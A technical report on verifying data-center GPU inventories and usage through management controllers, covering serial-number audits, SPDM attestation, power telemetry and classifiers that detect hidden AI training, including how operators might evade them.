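Most of these gaps should close without a visit. Suppose the operator starts the six idle servers over the next week, and all 48 of their GPUs appear. One silent controller has a loose cable, which accounts for another eight. Two of the five absent GPUs respond after a restart. The operator says it returned the three swapped GPUs under warranty, and the manufacturer confirms it has received two of them. That leaves 13 GPUs unaccounted for: eight behind the controller that is still silent, three at empty positions, one that the manufacturer never received, and one whose place is taken by the duplicate serial number.

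### Which gaps need an inspection

A reasonable rule is to inspect when an expected GPU has been missing for seven days and nobody except the operator has confirmed where it is. A photograph or repair form from the operator would not count as confirmation. If two running servers report the same serial number at the same time, and a second reading gives the same result, an inspection is needed whatever the operator's explanation.

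Under this rule, all 13 remaining GPUs at the example site need inspection. The inspector would visit at most seven servers: the silent one, up to three with empty positions, the two that share a serial number, and the one with the unconfirmed replacement. One person could probably do this in a day.

The seven-day limit is a compromise. With a one-day limit, the verifier would send people out to look at loose cables, while a limit of several months would give an operator who sold GPUs plenty of time to invent an explanation. The manufacturer's confirmations matter more than the exact number of days, because replacements are routine at this scale. If 5% of the GPUs failed each year, the site would replace 400 a year, or about eight a week, which is too many to investigate by hand.

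Servers that are switched off need the same deadline as running servers. Otherwise an operator could remove the GPUs from an idle server, leave its controller plugged in, and explain the missing records indefinitely by saying the server is off. Starting each idle server for a few minutes once a week would prevent this at little cost.

### The controller repeats what components report

So far the records have been incomplete or muddled, but not deliberately false. A hostile operator could falsify them, and the standards for building the inventory do little to prevent it. The management bus doesn't authenticate the components on it. Moore lists examples of parts that could exploit this: counterfeits, second-hand riser cards (small boards that connect other cards) and network cards with compromised firmware.

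The part data includes a checksum, a number that the controller recalculates to check that the data arrived intact. But DMTF specifies an ordinary CRC-32, which uses no secret key, so a device that sends false data can attach a correct checksum to it. The specification also defines commands for rewriting part data and notes that many fields are meant to be writable after assembly. This makes sense for fields like an owner's asset tag, but whether anyone can overwrite a GPU's serial number depends on how its maker implemented the commands, so a verifier would have to test each product.

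Rewritable identities are a practical concern with other components. Moore reports that the firmware on two generations of HPE's controller lists commands that permanently change a memory module's identity data as requiring only the lowest level of ordinary user account. Moore cautions that devices may enforce a different level.

Moore reports that the controller relies on components to supply the lengths and counts of their own data, so some of the code that reads their replies can overrun its memory. An attacker who used a component to exploit such a flaw might take over the controller and change every record it publishes, not only the component's own. Implants in controllers have already reported false version numbers for the controller's own firmware.

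At the example site, a hostile operator could therefore sell some of its GPUs and have the controllers keep reporting all 8,000 serial numbers. The agent would find no gap, so the inspection rule would never apply. So the verifier also needs to inspect some servers at random, including ones whose records look perfect.

The number of random inspections needed depends on the size of the fraud that the verifier wants to catch. If the operator had falsified the inventories of 50 of the 1,000 servers, which hold 400 GPUs, an inspector who opened 60 servers at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. If the operator had falsified only five, which hold 40 GPUs, the chance would be about 27%. Both figures assume that the operator can't move GPUs between servers during the visit. Random checks are therefore likely to detect large-scale smuggling but could easily miss the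 loss of a few dozen chips.

### What signed identities add

SPDM is a stronger check than a plain-text serial number. A cheap device imitating a GPU on the management bus could copy the serial number and even the certificate, but it couldn't sign the random number without the GPU's secret key.

Since each GPU has a different key, signatures also prevent double counting. An inspector could use them to investigate the serial number that two servers at the example site reported. If the two GPUs sign with different keys, there are two real GPUs and one of them has the wrong serial number. If only one can produce a valid signature, the other record is probably false.

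The verifier still has to match each key to an entry in the register. SPDM defines a standard certificate field for the manufacturer, product and serial number, but manufacturers don't have to fill it in. If they haven't, the verifier would need a table from the manufacturer that matches keys to serial numbers.

Signed firmware fingerprints, which SPDM calls measurements, are also much harder to fake than a version number, because modified firmware could keep reporting the original version. The verifier can get the correct fingerprints from the GPU's maker, which can include them in a firmware update package using the optional reference manifest field in DMTF's update format.

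Redfish exposes this information in two places. The processor record can link to a collection of certificates for identity and attestation, according to the schema table on the hosting company Selectel's site. That link was added in version 1.11 of the processor schema and the firmware version field in 1.7, so an older controller may well have the firmware version field but not the certificate link. A separate ComponentIntegrity record describes the component's SPDM support and can offer an action that returns signed measurements.

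If the controller generates the random number for that action, checks the signature itself and reports that the check passed, the verifier has to trust the controller. The controller can't forge the result if the verifier generates the number and receives the complete signed reply, because the controller then only relays messages. This adds little traffic. A signed reply with its certificates takes a few kilobytes, so challenging all 8,000 GPUs once a day would produce tens of megabytes.

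Support varies among GPUs already in service. The H100 is too old for attestation through Fleet Intelligence, but it has its own signing key, which the host's driver can use in confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's data from the server's owner. The older A100 lacks that mode. A GPU that can sign for the host's driver may still not sign for the controller, because that also depends on the server's wiring and the firmware of every controller in between. An agent can start by checking which components list SPDM among their message types. The verifier should treat the H100 serial numbers at the example site as unsigned until someone has tested the complete exchange on the exact server model.

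A valid signature doesn't prove where the GPU is. An operator with genuine GPUs at another site could forward the verifier's challenges to them and return the signed replies through the controllers at the example site. The signature also doesn't show what the GPU has been doing, so the verifier needs usage readings for that.

### GPUs that no controller reports

If 7,900 different GPUs sign the verifier's challenges on the same day, then at least 7,900 genuine GPUs exist and have power. Signatures can't establish a maximum, because the operator could have 500 more GPUs in a building next door, in servers that the verifier doesn't know about.

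Firmware inventories can miss GPUs even in known buildings. NVIDIA notes that some server models have no management controller. A GPU in a storeroom has no power, so it can't respond to queries. Even a server that reports could contain extra GPUs, because a controller that relies on preset addresses may never check other addresses. The host's operating system would normally detect these GPUs, so an agent with access to both lists could compare them, but a hostile operator controls the host and could falsify its list.

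The number of chips outside any such system could be large. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million frontier AI chips to a specific company. Epoch AI attributes about 1.12 million of these to China as a whole, and the rest belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Chips are even harder to locate than to trace to an owner. Epoch AI had identified the facilities that house only 15% of all frontier AI chips, although it was looking only for large facilities.

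How much uncounted chips matter depends on the policy. An export-control agency that wants to know whether a buyer still has the 8,000 GPUs on its license can work from a list of serial numbers, and chips elsewhere don't affect the answer. Enforcing a treaty that limits a country's total number of AI chips requires an upper bound on that total, which would mean combining controller inventories with production records and a search for undeclared sites.

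## Collecting GPU power and utilization readings through the controller

The agent needs usage readings to tell whether a GPU on the verifier's register is idle or training a model around the clock. On Nvidia's GB200 systems, the controller appears to offer an equivalent for every counter that host software used in a recent study of training detection. It is less clear which readings the controllers in older servers can get, including H100 servers like those at the example site.

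### From the GPU's sensors to Redfish

Engineers from Nvidia, Microsoft and Google have drafted a common standard for these readings through the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares data-center hardware designs. *OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces*, by Blocker, Bodner and colleagues, covers two layouts. A GPU on a plug-in card exchanges messages directly with the server's controller. GPUs that share a large baseboard, as in most eight-GPU servers, report through a second controller on that board.

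The GPU's firmware measures power and sends the reading to the controller over I2C or I3C, simple low-speed buses separate from the fast connections used for the GPU's work. In the OCP draft, the reading travels as a PLDM message carried by MCTP. The GPU provides a record for each sensor that gives its number, its unit and the component it belongs to. Sensor 10, for example, might be the temperature of GPU 1 in degrees Celsius. Once the controller has these records, it only has to request sensor 10, and the GPU returns a value.

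The draft requires GPU makers to support such requests once a second. Its mandatory sensors cover temperature, power, voltage regulators and health, but not utilization. The draft leaves performance counters to later standards and to makers' own messages. OpenBMC's code for Nvidia GPUs relies on Nvidia's own messages even to read a temperature. An agent that supported only standard PLDM sensors would probably get little data from an Nvidia GPU.

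On a shared baseboard, the board's controller publishes most readings over Redfish, either on a page for each GPU that shows its current values or in a metric report that collects many values into a single reply. A report definition sets which values the report contains and how often the controller updates it. Software can fetch the report when needed, or subscribe to events and have the controller send each new report.

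An agent would have to handle two formats for GPU power readings. According to NVIDIA's *Redfish API*, H100 and H200 systems use a metric report that lists the average power of each GPU, the processors, the memory and the whole server. The newer B200 and GB200 systems have a page for each GPU with its instantaneous power, temperature and total energy use. Support also varies among server makers. Lenovo offers the per-GPU power page only for Nvidia GPUs in AMD-based systems, while Cisco's 2026 guide to one of its GPU servers covers both Redfish monitoring and event delivery.

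### Nine host counters and their equivalents

Host software usually reads an Nvidia GPU's counters through the Nvidia Management Library (NVML). *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine NVML counters, read once a second, to recognize AI training. Every Nvidia GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 provides these counters.

The table compares these nine with the Redfish readings that the manual for NVIDIA's Mission Control software lists for GB200 systems. The last four rows show useful signals that are not among the nine. The rates come from the OCP draft and may differ on a GB200 system.

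| Signal | NVML on the host | Controller on a GB200 system | Rate in the OCP draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Watts | Watts | 1 second |
| Temperature | °C | °C, for the GPU and its memory | 1 second |
| Compute clock | MHz | Operating speed, MHz | Not specified |
| Memory clock | MHz | Memory operating speed, MHz | Not specified |
| GPU utilization | % | Several measures of activity, % | "Seconds" |
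| Memory utilization | % | Memory bandwidth utilization, % | "Seconds" |
| Memory used | MB | Share of capacity, % | "Seconds" |
| PCIe data sent | MB/s | Bytes sent, and bandwidth | "Seconds" |
| PCIe data received | MB/s | Bytes received, and bandwidth | "Seconds" |
| Total energy | Not among the nine | Joules | Not specified |
| Traffic between GPUs | Not among the nine | Bandwidth in each direction | "Seconds" |
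| Matrix-unit (tensor core) activity | Not among the nine | % | "Seconds" |
| Errors | Not among the nine | Counts of memory and PCIe errors | "Seconds" |

The GB200's controller can apparently obtain all nine, but some are only approximate equivalents. NVML's GPU utilization is the share of time that any program was running on the GPU. The controller offers several narrower measures, such as how busy the compute units are, but Nvidia's manual doesn't describe most of them. Developers would have to run known programs and compare the two sets of readings. The memory use readings may also be coarser. If the controller rounds to a whole percent, each step on a GPU with 192 GB of memory is about 1.9 GB.

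Nvidia cautions that the list is only indicative, because the available readings vary with the hardware and especially the firmware. An agent should therefore check which readings each server offers after every firmware update.

For H100 servers, the metric report in Nvidia's Redfish guide includes only one of the nine readings, power. Nvidia designed that report for managing power, so the controller may well provide the other eight elsewhere, but someone would have to check on a real server. Nvidia's *Collateral References* lists an out-of-band specification for eight-GPU boards of the H100's generation, along with a telemetry catalog. It gives their document numbers on NVOnline, Nvidia's partner portal, so a verifier would probably have to ask Nvidia or the server maker for the documents.

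### How old a reading can be

Nvidia's program for reading GPUs from a controller is called nsmd. According to the documentation that accompanies Yadav's *Correct event supported check in nsmEventConfig*, a small correction to the program, nsmd reads priority sensors every 150 milliseconds and some utilization figures, such as those for video decoding, every second. It reads most other changing values in rotation, in the time left after the priority sensors.

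Readings in the rotation can be several seconds old. If the priority sensors take up 100 of every 150 milliseconds and each other reading takes 5 milliseconds, the program takes ten other readings per cycle. With 300 in the rotation, each one is updated only every 4.5 seconds. An agent that polled once a second would receive the same value four or five times in a row.

The rate also depends on the firmware version and its settings. Iwaneczko's *Reverted sensor management by removing GPM sensors and updating logic*, another change to nsmd, put the one-second group into the rotation. Google's configuration for GB200 systems has a priority setting for individual readings, and OpenBMC has an optional setting for how often to poll a sensor. An operator who builds its own controller firmware could therefore slow the readings without falsifying them. The verifier should specify a minimum rate and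 check it by measuring how often the values change.

### What a one-second average hides

Suppose an H100 draws 700 watts for most of a second but drops to 200 watts for 100 milliseconds while it waits for data from other GPUs. The average for that second is 0.9 × 700 + 0.1 × 200 = 650 watts. A GPU that draws a steady 650 watts produces the same reading, and so does one that drops from 700 to 450 watts for 200 milliseconds. If the first GPU's dip falls across the boundary between two seconds, with 50 milliseconds in each, both readings are 675 watts, so the dip looks half as deep.

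An instantaneous reading at a random moment in that second has a 10% chance of landing in the dip. But if the dips recur exactly once a second and the agent also polls exactly once a second, every reading lands at the same point in the cycle. The verifier would then see a constant 700 watts or a constant 200 watts, either of which is misleading. Varying the polling interval slightly avoids this.

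For an H100, the verifier would have to work with power averages over an unknown period, since Nvidia's guide doesn't specify it. OpenBMC's code for Nvidia GPUs also provides a peak power reading, which helps a little. If the average over some period is 650 watts and the peak is 700, the load was not steady, but the verifier still can't tell how far it dropped.

Energy totals are better than power readings for measuring use over longer periods. If two readings of a GPU's total energy, taken 60 seconds apart, differ by 39,000 joules, the GPU averaged 650 watts, even if power readings in between are missing. The B200 and GB200 provide this total for each GPU. The H100 report has energy totals for the processors and memory, but not for the GPUs.

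Comparing servers also requires accurate clocks. GPUs in a large training run often pause together, a sign that they are working on the same job. If two controllers' clocks differ by half a second, a shared 100-millisecond pause looks like two unrelated ones. Controllers can set their clocks from a time server, but the operator usually runs that server, so the verifier's collector should also record when each reading arrives.

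### How accurate the power readings are

NVIDIA's Redfish guide describes the GPU power reading as instantaneous power in watts but gives no error margin. Its sample reply lists the same GPU's total energy as both 12,345.67 joules and 1.234 kilowatt-hours, which differ by a factor of about 360. The numbers are presumably placeholders, but developers should check the units on a real server.

Rahman and Tajdari compared the power readings from one desktop GPU with those from a smart plug during 49 workloads, matching the times to within half a second. This is a reasonable check on the general pattern, but the plug measured the whole computer and the GPU readings came through the host. A verifier would need to repeat the test with a data-center GPU, a calibrated meter and readings from the controller.

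Errors that all the sensors share affect the total much more than random ones. Suppose each power sensor at the example site could be wrong by 5%, or 35 watts at full load. If the errors were independent, they would mostly cancel out, and the total for 8,000 GPUs would typically be off by about 3 kilowatts. If every sensor read 5% low because of a common design fault, the total would be off by 280 kilowatts, which is the power that 400 GPUs use at full load.

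### Choosing how to collect the data

Polling is simpler, but streaming works better at scale. If each GPU has its own page, reading power once a second across 1,000 eight-GPU servers takes 8,000 requests a second. Metric reports cut this to 1,000, and with event subscriptions the collector doesn't need to send requests. Some server makers charge extra for streaming, though. A stream can also stop if a controller restarts and loses its subscription, so the collector should still poll each server every few minutes.

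The agent can send every reading or only summaries. If it replaced each minute's 60 readings of a signal with five numbers (the average, minimum, maximum, spread and latest value), the example site would send about 2 GB a day instead of 25 GB. The operator would also reveal less about its business. But summaries discard the order of events within each minute, which the verifier would want to see if something looked odd.

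A reasonable compromise is for the controller to send summaries and keep a day of raw readings in its memory. The verifier could then pick a few servers and hours at random and ask for their raw readings. The controller could include a hash of each hour's raw readings with the summaries so that the verifier can detect later edits. The hash would not reveal whether the readings were already false when the controller recorded them.

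### Checking against power supplies and meters

Rahman and Tajdari note that their results hold only if nobody can tamper with the counters or substitute false data on the way to the monitor. Collecting readings through the controller protects them from a tenant who controls only the host, but not from the operator, and attestation covers the firmware but not the readings. The verifier therefore needs to compare the readings with other measurements.

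GB200 systems can measure power at several points, some more independent of the server than others. Chips on the power distribution board measure the current entering the server, but their readings pass through the server's controllers, where malicious firmware could falsify them. Power supplies in a separate shelf are more independent. In the rack that Janjua and colleagues emulated, these supplies report over their own serial cable to OpenBMC firmware for the rack. A sealed meter owned by the verifier and placed on the rack's power feed is the best option.

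How much a meter can detect depends on how many servers it covers. Suppose a busy server at the example site uses 8.5 kilowatts, the figure in Nvidia's sample report, of which its eight GPUs use 5.2. After losses in the power supplies, it draws about 9 kilowatts from the rack, and a rack of four such servers draws 36. If one server falsely reported that its GPUs were nearly idle, at about 60 watts each, the meter would read about 5 kilowatts more than the servers' reports implied. That is 14% of the rack's total, a gap large enough for even a cheap meter to detect.

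False readings from a single GPU would be harder to detect, because the missing power would be under 2% of the rack's total and changes in fan speed or processor load could easily hide it. A single meter for the whole site would be even less sensitive. The site draws about 9 megawatts, so a meter accurate to 1% could be off by 90 kilowatts, enough to hide 18 servers with 144 GPUs. Rack meters are worth their cost if the verifier wants to check individual servers.

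In liquid-cooled racks, heat provides another check, because nearly all the electricity a GPU uses turns into heat. Nvidia's manual lists the flow and the supply and return temperatures for the GB200's cooling units. Water that flows at 100 liters a minute and warms by 10 °C carries away about 70 kilowatts. If the servers on that cooling loop report a total of 20 kilowatts, the verifier should investigate.

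### Faults that look like tampering

GPUs often fail in ways that look suspicious even when no one is cheating. In *When GPUs Fail Quietly*, Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel (2026) studied failures at a computing center in Göttingen, Germany. They found seven cases in which a GPU "fell off the bus", meaning that the host could no longer reach it. They had complete records for five. The GPUs' power, temperature and clock readings showed little or no warning before some or all of the GPUs' readings disappeared.

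A hostile operator who blocked a GPU's readings would create much the same gap. The server's total power is a good way to tell a blocked reading from a real failure. When a busy GPU fails, the server's power draw should fall by several hundred watts. If the draw stays the same, the GPU is probably still running. The readings in Göttingen came through the host, so a controller on a separate bus might still reach some GPUs that the host can no longer reach.

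| What the verifier sees | Common innocent cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU's readings disappear | Failed GPU | See whether the server's power fell at the same moment |
| All readings from a server stop | Network fault or controller restart | Compare the rack meter before and during the gap |
| One signal disappears from many servers | Firmware update | Compare the date with the update records, then test one server |
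| A power reading never changes | Crashed sensor program | See whether the GPU's energy total is still rising |
| GPU power is low but server power is high | Faulty sensor or heavy processor load | Read the processors' power, then run a known program on the GPU |
| A long series of readings repeats exactly | Software that resends stored data | Compare the times and energy totals, then request fresh readings |

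To help with diagnosis, Nvidia's nsmd also counts each device's successful updates, timeouts, other errors and slow readings of the priority sensors. If a GPU stops responding, its timeout count should keep rising, whereas if nsmd itself crashes, all the counts stop. Malicious firmware could falsify these counts too, so they are more useful for explaining gaps in a careless operator's readings than for clearing a hostile operator of suspicion.

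Repeated gaps from the same server are not strong evidence of tampering. All five Göttingen failures with complete records occurred on two servers, three of them on one. Gaps that coincide with high readings on the rack meter are much more suspicious. In those cases, an inspector could ask the operator to run a known program on the server at a time the inspector chooses, then compare the controller's readings with the meter's.

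## Telling AI training from other work by its telemetry

A busy GPU could be training a new model, running a finished one for users, or simulating the weather. Researchers showed in 2026 that software can usually use power draw and a few similar readings to tell these workloads apart, as long as nobody disguises them. But they took their readings from the host or from external sensors, so an agent that relies on the management controller would probably be less accurate.

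### Why training leaves a mark

Training repeats a three-part step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of examples and makes predictions. The backward pass calculates how much each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) contributed to the errors, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The optimizer update then changes the parameters. Inference, the use of a finished model, needs only the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it.

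Patterns over time are more useful for identifying training than this ratio or a fixed measure. The ratio isn't enough by itself, because a GPU could equally be running inference on three times as much text. Rahman and Tajdari also tried a fixed measure, the amount of arithmetic a program does for each byte it moves to or from memory, but 101 of 286 non-training setups on an H100 fell within the range typical of training.

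According to *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026), the clearest pattern in the power draw of a training run comes from the optimizer update. Memory speed limits this part of the training step, so the GPU's arithmetic units are partly idle and its power draw dips. In large runs, the GPUs also have to exchange results after each backward pass, and they all draw less power while they wait. The cycle typically takes about a second.

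Inference has a less regular rhythm than training because users' requests arrive at irregular times. Its two phases also load the GPU differently. Reading the prompt, known as prefill, involves heavy arithmetic and can look a lot like training. Generating the answer, known as decode, depends more on memory speed.

### Recognizing training from nine host counters

Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 test runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as physics simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Their software split the once-a-second readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 numbers for each, including average power, the spread of memory use, and how closely each power reading resembled the one ten seconds earlier.

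A random forest, a set of decision trees (400 in this case) that vote on the answer, then classifies the GPU's work from these numbers in two stages. The first determines whether the GPU is doing AI work, and the second determines whether that work is training. The second stage uses patterns over time rather than absolute levels such as average watts, which makes it less likely to misclassify a large model as a training run.

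The classifier correctly labeled 98.2% of windows from runs it had not learned from. It flagged 98.9% of the windows of AI training (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. It did almost as well with five-second windows. When the researchers left one GPU model out of the training data and tested on it, accuracy stayed above 99%. A classifier trained on a single consumer GPU did much worse on data-center chips, with accuracy often below 50%, so a verifier would need examples from a range of hardware.

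The results are strong, but they depend on counters that are read through the host and have not been falsified. The tests also covered at most eight GPUs in one server and left out inference that serves many users at once, which may well be the most common work in a commercial data center.

### What changes with only the controller's readings

An agent on the controller could have far fewer readings to work with. On the example site's H100 servers, it might get only power readings, and only about 20 of the classifier's 166 inputs come from power alone. Developers would have to train a new classifier on the controller's readings and measure its accuracy.

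The readings would also arrive more slowly. In *Online Anomaly Detection in HPC Systems* (2019), researchers monitored a 45-server supercomputer partly through its management controllers and received new values every 5 or 10 seconds. For detailed power readings, they fitted a separate measuring board to each server. At five-second intervals, a 30-second window contains six values instead of 30, very few for finding a pattern over time.

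Slow readings make the one-second training cycle especially hard to detect, because this takes at least two readings per cycle. An agent that polls once a second would miss it. Nvidia's nsmd program reads its priority sensors every 150 milliseconds, which would be fast enough if GPU power were one of them and the GPU did not average its power over a longer period. Rahman and Tajdari could use one reading a second because they combined several signals and looked for slower patterns.

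Some controllers give no usable readings. *A Beginner's Guide to Power and Energy Measurement and Estimation* (2024) describes a study that collected server power through 1,440 HPE iLO controllers. Some of them regularly returned zeros or impossible values, and the researchers excluded any series of readings that never changed. A verifier couldn't exclude servers with unusable readings, because a hostile operator could then run anything on them.

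The classifier may also not fit on the controller. A forest of 400 large trees could take up several megabytes, which is too much for a controller with 4 MB of writable flash. Rahman and Tajdari also tested logistic regression, a simpler method that would need only about a kilobyte, but it reached 89.8% accuracy and made more than five times as many errors as the forest. Sending the readings to a central server that runs the forest avoids this loss of accuracy.

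### Sensors outside the server

An external sensor avoids the problem of false counters, which a better classifier can't fix. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and took ten million readings a second in five-second recordings. The 930 ordinary recordings covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work.

The classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy on language models that were not in its training data. Accuracy was still around 95% at a lower sampling rate of about 38,000 readings a second. But even that rate is tens of thousands of times higher than a typical controller's, so the result is weak evidence of what an agent on the controller could do.

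A newer study, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), used the same kind of GPU and probe but tested instead whether the GPU's current matches the work the operator declared. The software learns only from recordings of declared work and raises an alarm when at least three of five consecutive windows look unfamiliar. It caught all 188 hidden training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. However, the GPU was idle for most of those hours and ran declared inference for less than half an hour.

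An alarm from this method means that the work was undeclared, not that it was training. A physics simulation that the operator forgot to declare would also trigger it, as would a program that ran the computations of training but threw away every update. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but doesn't by itself show that anyone broke the rules.

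The method depends on good recordings of the declared work. If they leave out a type of declared work, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, so the verifier quickly notices. But if the operator trains a model while the verifier is making the recordings, the monitor can later miss hidden training without raising any alarms on declared work. The verifier therefore needs to supervise the recordings and occasionally run known training to check that the monitor responds. The recordings also need to cover more than one day. In a small test, software that had learned from a single run flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

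Power meters that cover many servers are cheaper per GPU. Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, identified the programs running on a whole rack from one power sensor, though the people running them were not trying to hide anything. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, extended the idea to an entire data center with a single meter. They looked for the regular rise and fall in power use from a large training run and tracked it as it sped up or slowed down. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, at a 1% false-alarm rate.

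Those results come from simulated power data, and no one has yet confirmed them at a real site. Detection fell from nearly 100% to 33% when the meter took one reading a second instead of two, and averaging each reading over a full second reduced it just as much. Because the method detects a rhythm in power use, a large batch of inference that repeats at regular intervals could also trigger it.

### How well the methods catch disguised training

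Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise over five rounds, retraining their classifier after each one. Once trained on examples of a disguise, the classifier detected it every time. Detection of unfamiliar disguises averaged about 95% when the evader had no access to the classifier, but only 43–87% for the hardest ones, which they designed by studying how the classifier worked.

Disguises that spread training across several GPUs were much less successful, with detection rates of at least 99.6%. This is encouraging because any training run large enough to interest a regulator needs many GPUs.

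Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 680 traces of training hidden by four disguises. Their classifier caught at least 99% of the training under three of them, even though it had not been trained on the disguise being tested. It caught 48–88% under the fourth, depending on the language model. Adding a rule that detects the optimizer update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also cut training speed by 28–69%, which would lengthen a 36-day training run at the example site to between 50 and 116 days.

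In the simulated data center, only one of eight approaches to hiding training concealed much of it from the meter. Its strongest version hid training in 73% of five-minute windows, but over a full day the detection method still caught 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In a small test on real hardware, an operator using that version needed 93% more computation to train a model to the same quality. Another version hid less and needed 267% more. The test used a tiny model, and the extra computation needed could be quite different for a frontier model.

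Kimpson's comparison with declared work did best, flagging at least 99.9% of windows with disguised training. But none of the disguises was adapted to that method, and the tests left out the kind of disguise that had worked best in the earlier studies.

Unlike GPU counters, the controller can also read the power draw of the whole server. In Rahman and Tajdari's smart-plug test, power use outside the GPU was 68–80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180–230 watts during several of the disguises, which gave the main processor a lot of extra work. An agent that compared server power with GPU power might therefore flag unusual activity even when the GPU's own readings looked normal.

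### How many flags would be right

The effect of a 3.06% false-positive rate depends on how common training is. The table applies Rahman and Tajdari's figures to 10,000 windows.

| Share of windows with training | Training windows flagged | Other windows flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 495 | 291 | 63% |
| 1% | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 306 | 3% |

The classifier's error rates are the same in all three rows. The share of correct flags falls because there is less training to find and more ordinary work to mistake for it. In Rahman and Tajdari's data, where 62% of the runs were training, about 97% of flags were correct. A verifier who expected a similar share at a site that mostly runs inference would greatly overestimate how many flags were correct.

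At the example site, 8,000 GPUs produce about 23 million separate 30-second windows a day. If none of them contained training, the classifier would still flag about 705,000 as training. Kimpson's method raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one GPU. At that rate, 8,000 GPUs would produce about 900 false alarms an hour, although a single alarm is a very rough basis for an estimate.

The verifier can make the classifier stricter, but a stricter classifier misses more training. If 1% of windows contain training, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.11%, with no loss of recall, for 90% of flags to be right. Combining many windows before raising an alarm is easier, but it helps less than it might seem.

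### Why repeated windows are not independent

Suppose the verifier acts only after ten flags in a row from the same GPU. If each window had an independent 3.06% chance of a false flag, the chance of ten false flags in a row would be less than one in a quadrillion.

A job that looks like training in one window will probably look like training in the next, because it is still doing the same thing. In the worst case, 3.06% of ordinary jobs would trigger the classifier in every window and the rest would never trigger it, so ten flags in a row would be no stronger evidence of training than one.

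Something similar happened when Kimpson tried Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on new recordings. One classifier labeled every window of prefill as training, so watching for longer would not have helped. The other mislabeled only 2.4% of prefill windows as training but completely missed one run of disguised training. A verifier could not have predicted from the classifiers themselves which result to expect.

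The same problem applies across GPUs. If one inference job runs on 800 GPUs and triggers the classifier on all of them, the verifier has one suspicious job, not 800 independent pieces of evidence. Rahman and Tajdari's windows also overlapped by half, so neighboring windows shared many readings.

Kimpson and colleagues combined windows more carefully in their simulated data center. They first scored 5,000 windows from a site without a large training run. For each new window, they calculated p, roughly the share of those 5,000 that scored at least as high, and converted it into a weight of 1 ÷ (2√p). They kept a running product of the weights through the day and raised an alarm when it passed 1,000. A surprising window with p = 0.01 has a weight of 5, which raises the product, while an ordinary one with p = 0.5 has a weight of 0.71, which lowers it.

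The method raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. But its guarantee assumes that false signals in different windows are independent. At a real site, an unusual but lawful job could run for weeks and keep raising the total.

The safest approach is to measure false alarms per job, using work the site is known to run. If each of the 1,000 servers at the example site ran one new job a day and 3% of those jobs resembled training, the verifier would have to ask about roughly 30 jobs a day. The operator could explain many of them together, since the same programs tend to recur.

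### How much computation a power meter can rule out

Many rules depend on how much training took place, not just whether any did. A classifier can provide a rough upper limit on that amount. If it flagged 500 of the example site's servers continuously for 30 days, those 4,000 GPUs could have performed at most about 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold. At a more realistic 40% of peak speed, they would have performed about 4 × 10^24.

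This only works if the classifier finds all the training. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) instead asked how much hidden computation of any kind could go undetected by a perfectly accurate power meter. Their verifier knows what work the operator declared and how much energy the GPU used. But the energy needed for an operation varies, so the same total could come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or many that each use little.

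The calculation uses the following quantities. The energy figures are for an A100, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, and the researchers either measured or adopted them.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| M | Most operations the GPU could perform in the period, in the declared number format | 312 trillion a second |
| C | Declared operations | Operator's choice |
| u | Share of capacity that the declared work uses, C ÷ M | Operator's choice |
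| H | Hidden operations | Unknown |
| β | Hidden operations as a share of capacity, H ÷ M | The result |
| a, b | Lowest and highest energy for a declared operation | 1.10 and 2.19 |
| s | Lowest energy for a hidden operation | 0.51 |
| w | Uncertainty in the GPU's overhead energy, divided by M | 0.13 |
| g | Top speed of hidden work compared with declared work | 2 |

The bound follows in five steps:

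1. The meter's total is the energy of the declared work, plus the energy of any hidden work, plus overhead, such as the power that an idle GPU draws.
2. Honest work could use as much as b for each operation, with overhead at its highest. The verifier has to accept any total up to that level.
3. The declared work might actually have used only a for each operation, with overhead at its lowest. That leaves C × (b − a) + M × w of energy that could have gone to hidden work.
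4. Each hidden operation uses at least s, so H can't be more than that energy divided by s. Dividing by M gives the energy limit: β ≤ (u × (b − a) + w) ÷ s.
5. Hidden work also needs time. The declared work takes up at least a share u of the period, and hidden work can run up to g times as fast in what remains. The time limit is therefore β ≤ g × (1 − u).

Both limits apply, so the smaller one counts. More declared work provides more cover for hidden energy use but leaves less time for hidden work. The worst case is where the two limits are equal. With the A100 figures, this happens at u = 0.42, where both limits give a β of about 1.16.

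The verifier can't use the meter to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the GPU could do in its declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work uses 8-bit whole numbers, which an A100 processes twice as fast as the declared 16-bit numbers. It assumes that the declared work ran and that the verifier has confirmed its number format. The second assumption matters a lot because changing the format altered the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, while changing the data altered it by a factor of a little under two.

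The 1.16 is a cautious upper bound because it sets every unknown to the value that most helps the operator, and perhaps no real program could achieve all those values at once. In the measurements, the hidden operations that used the least energy were multiplications of zeros, which do no useful work. If hidden work has to use 16-bit numbers, as large training runs generally would, the bound falls to 0.66.

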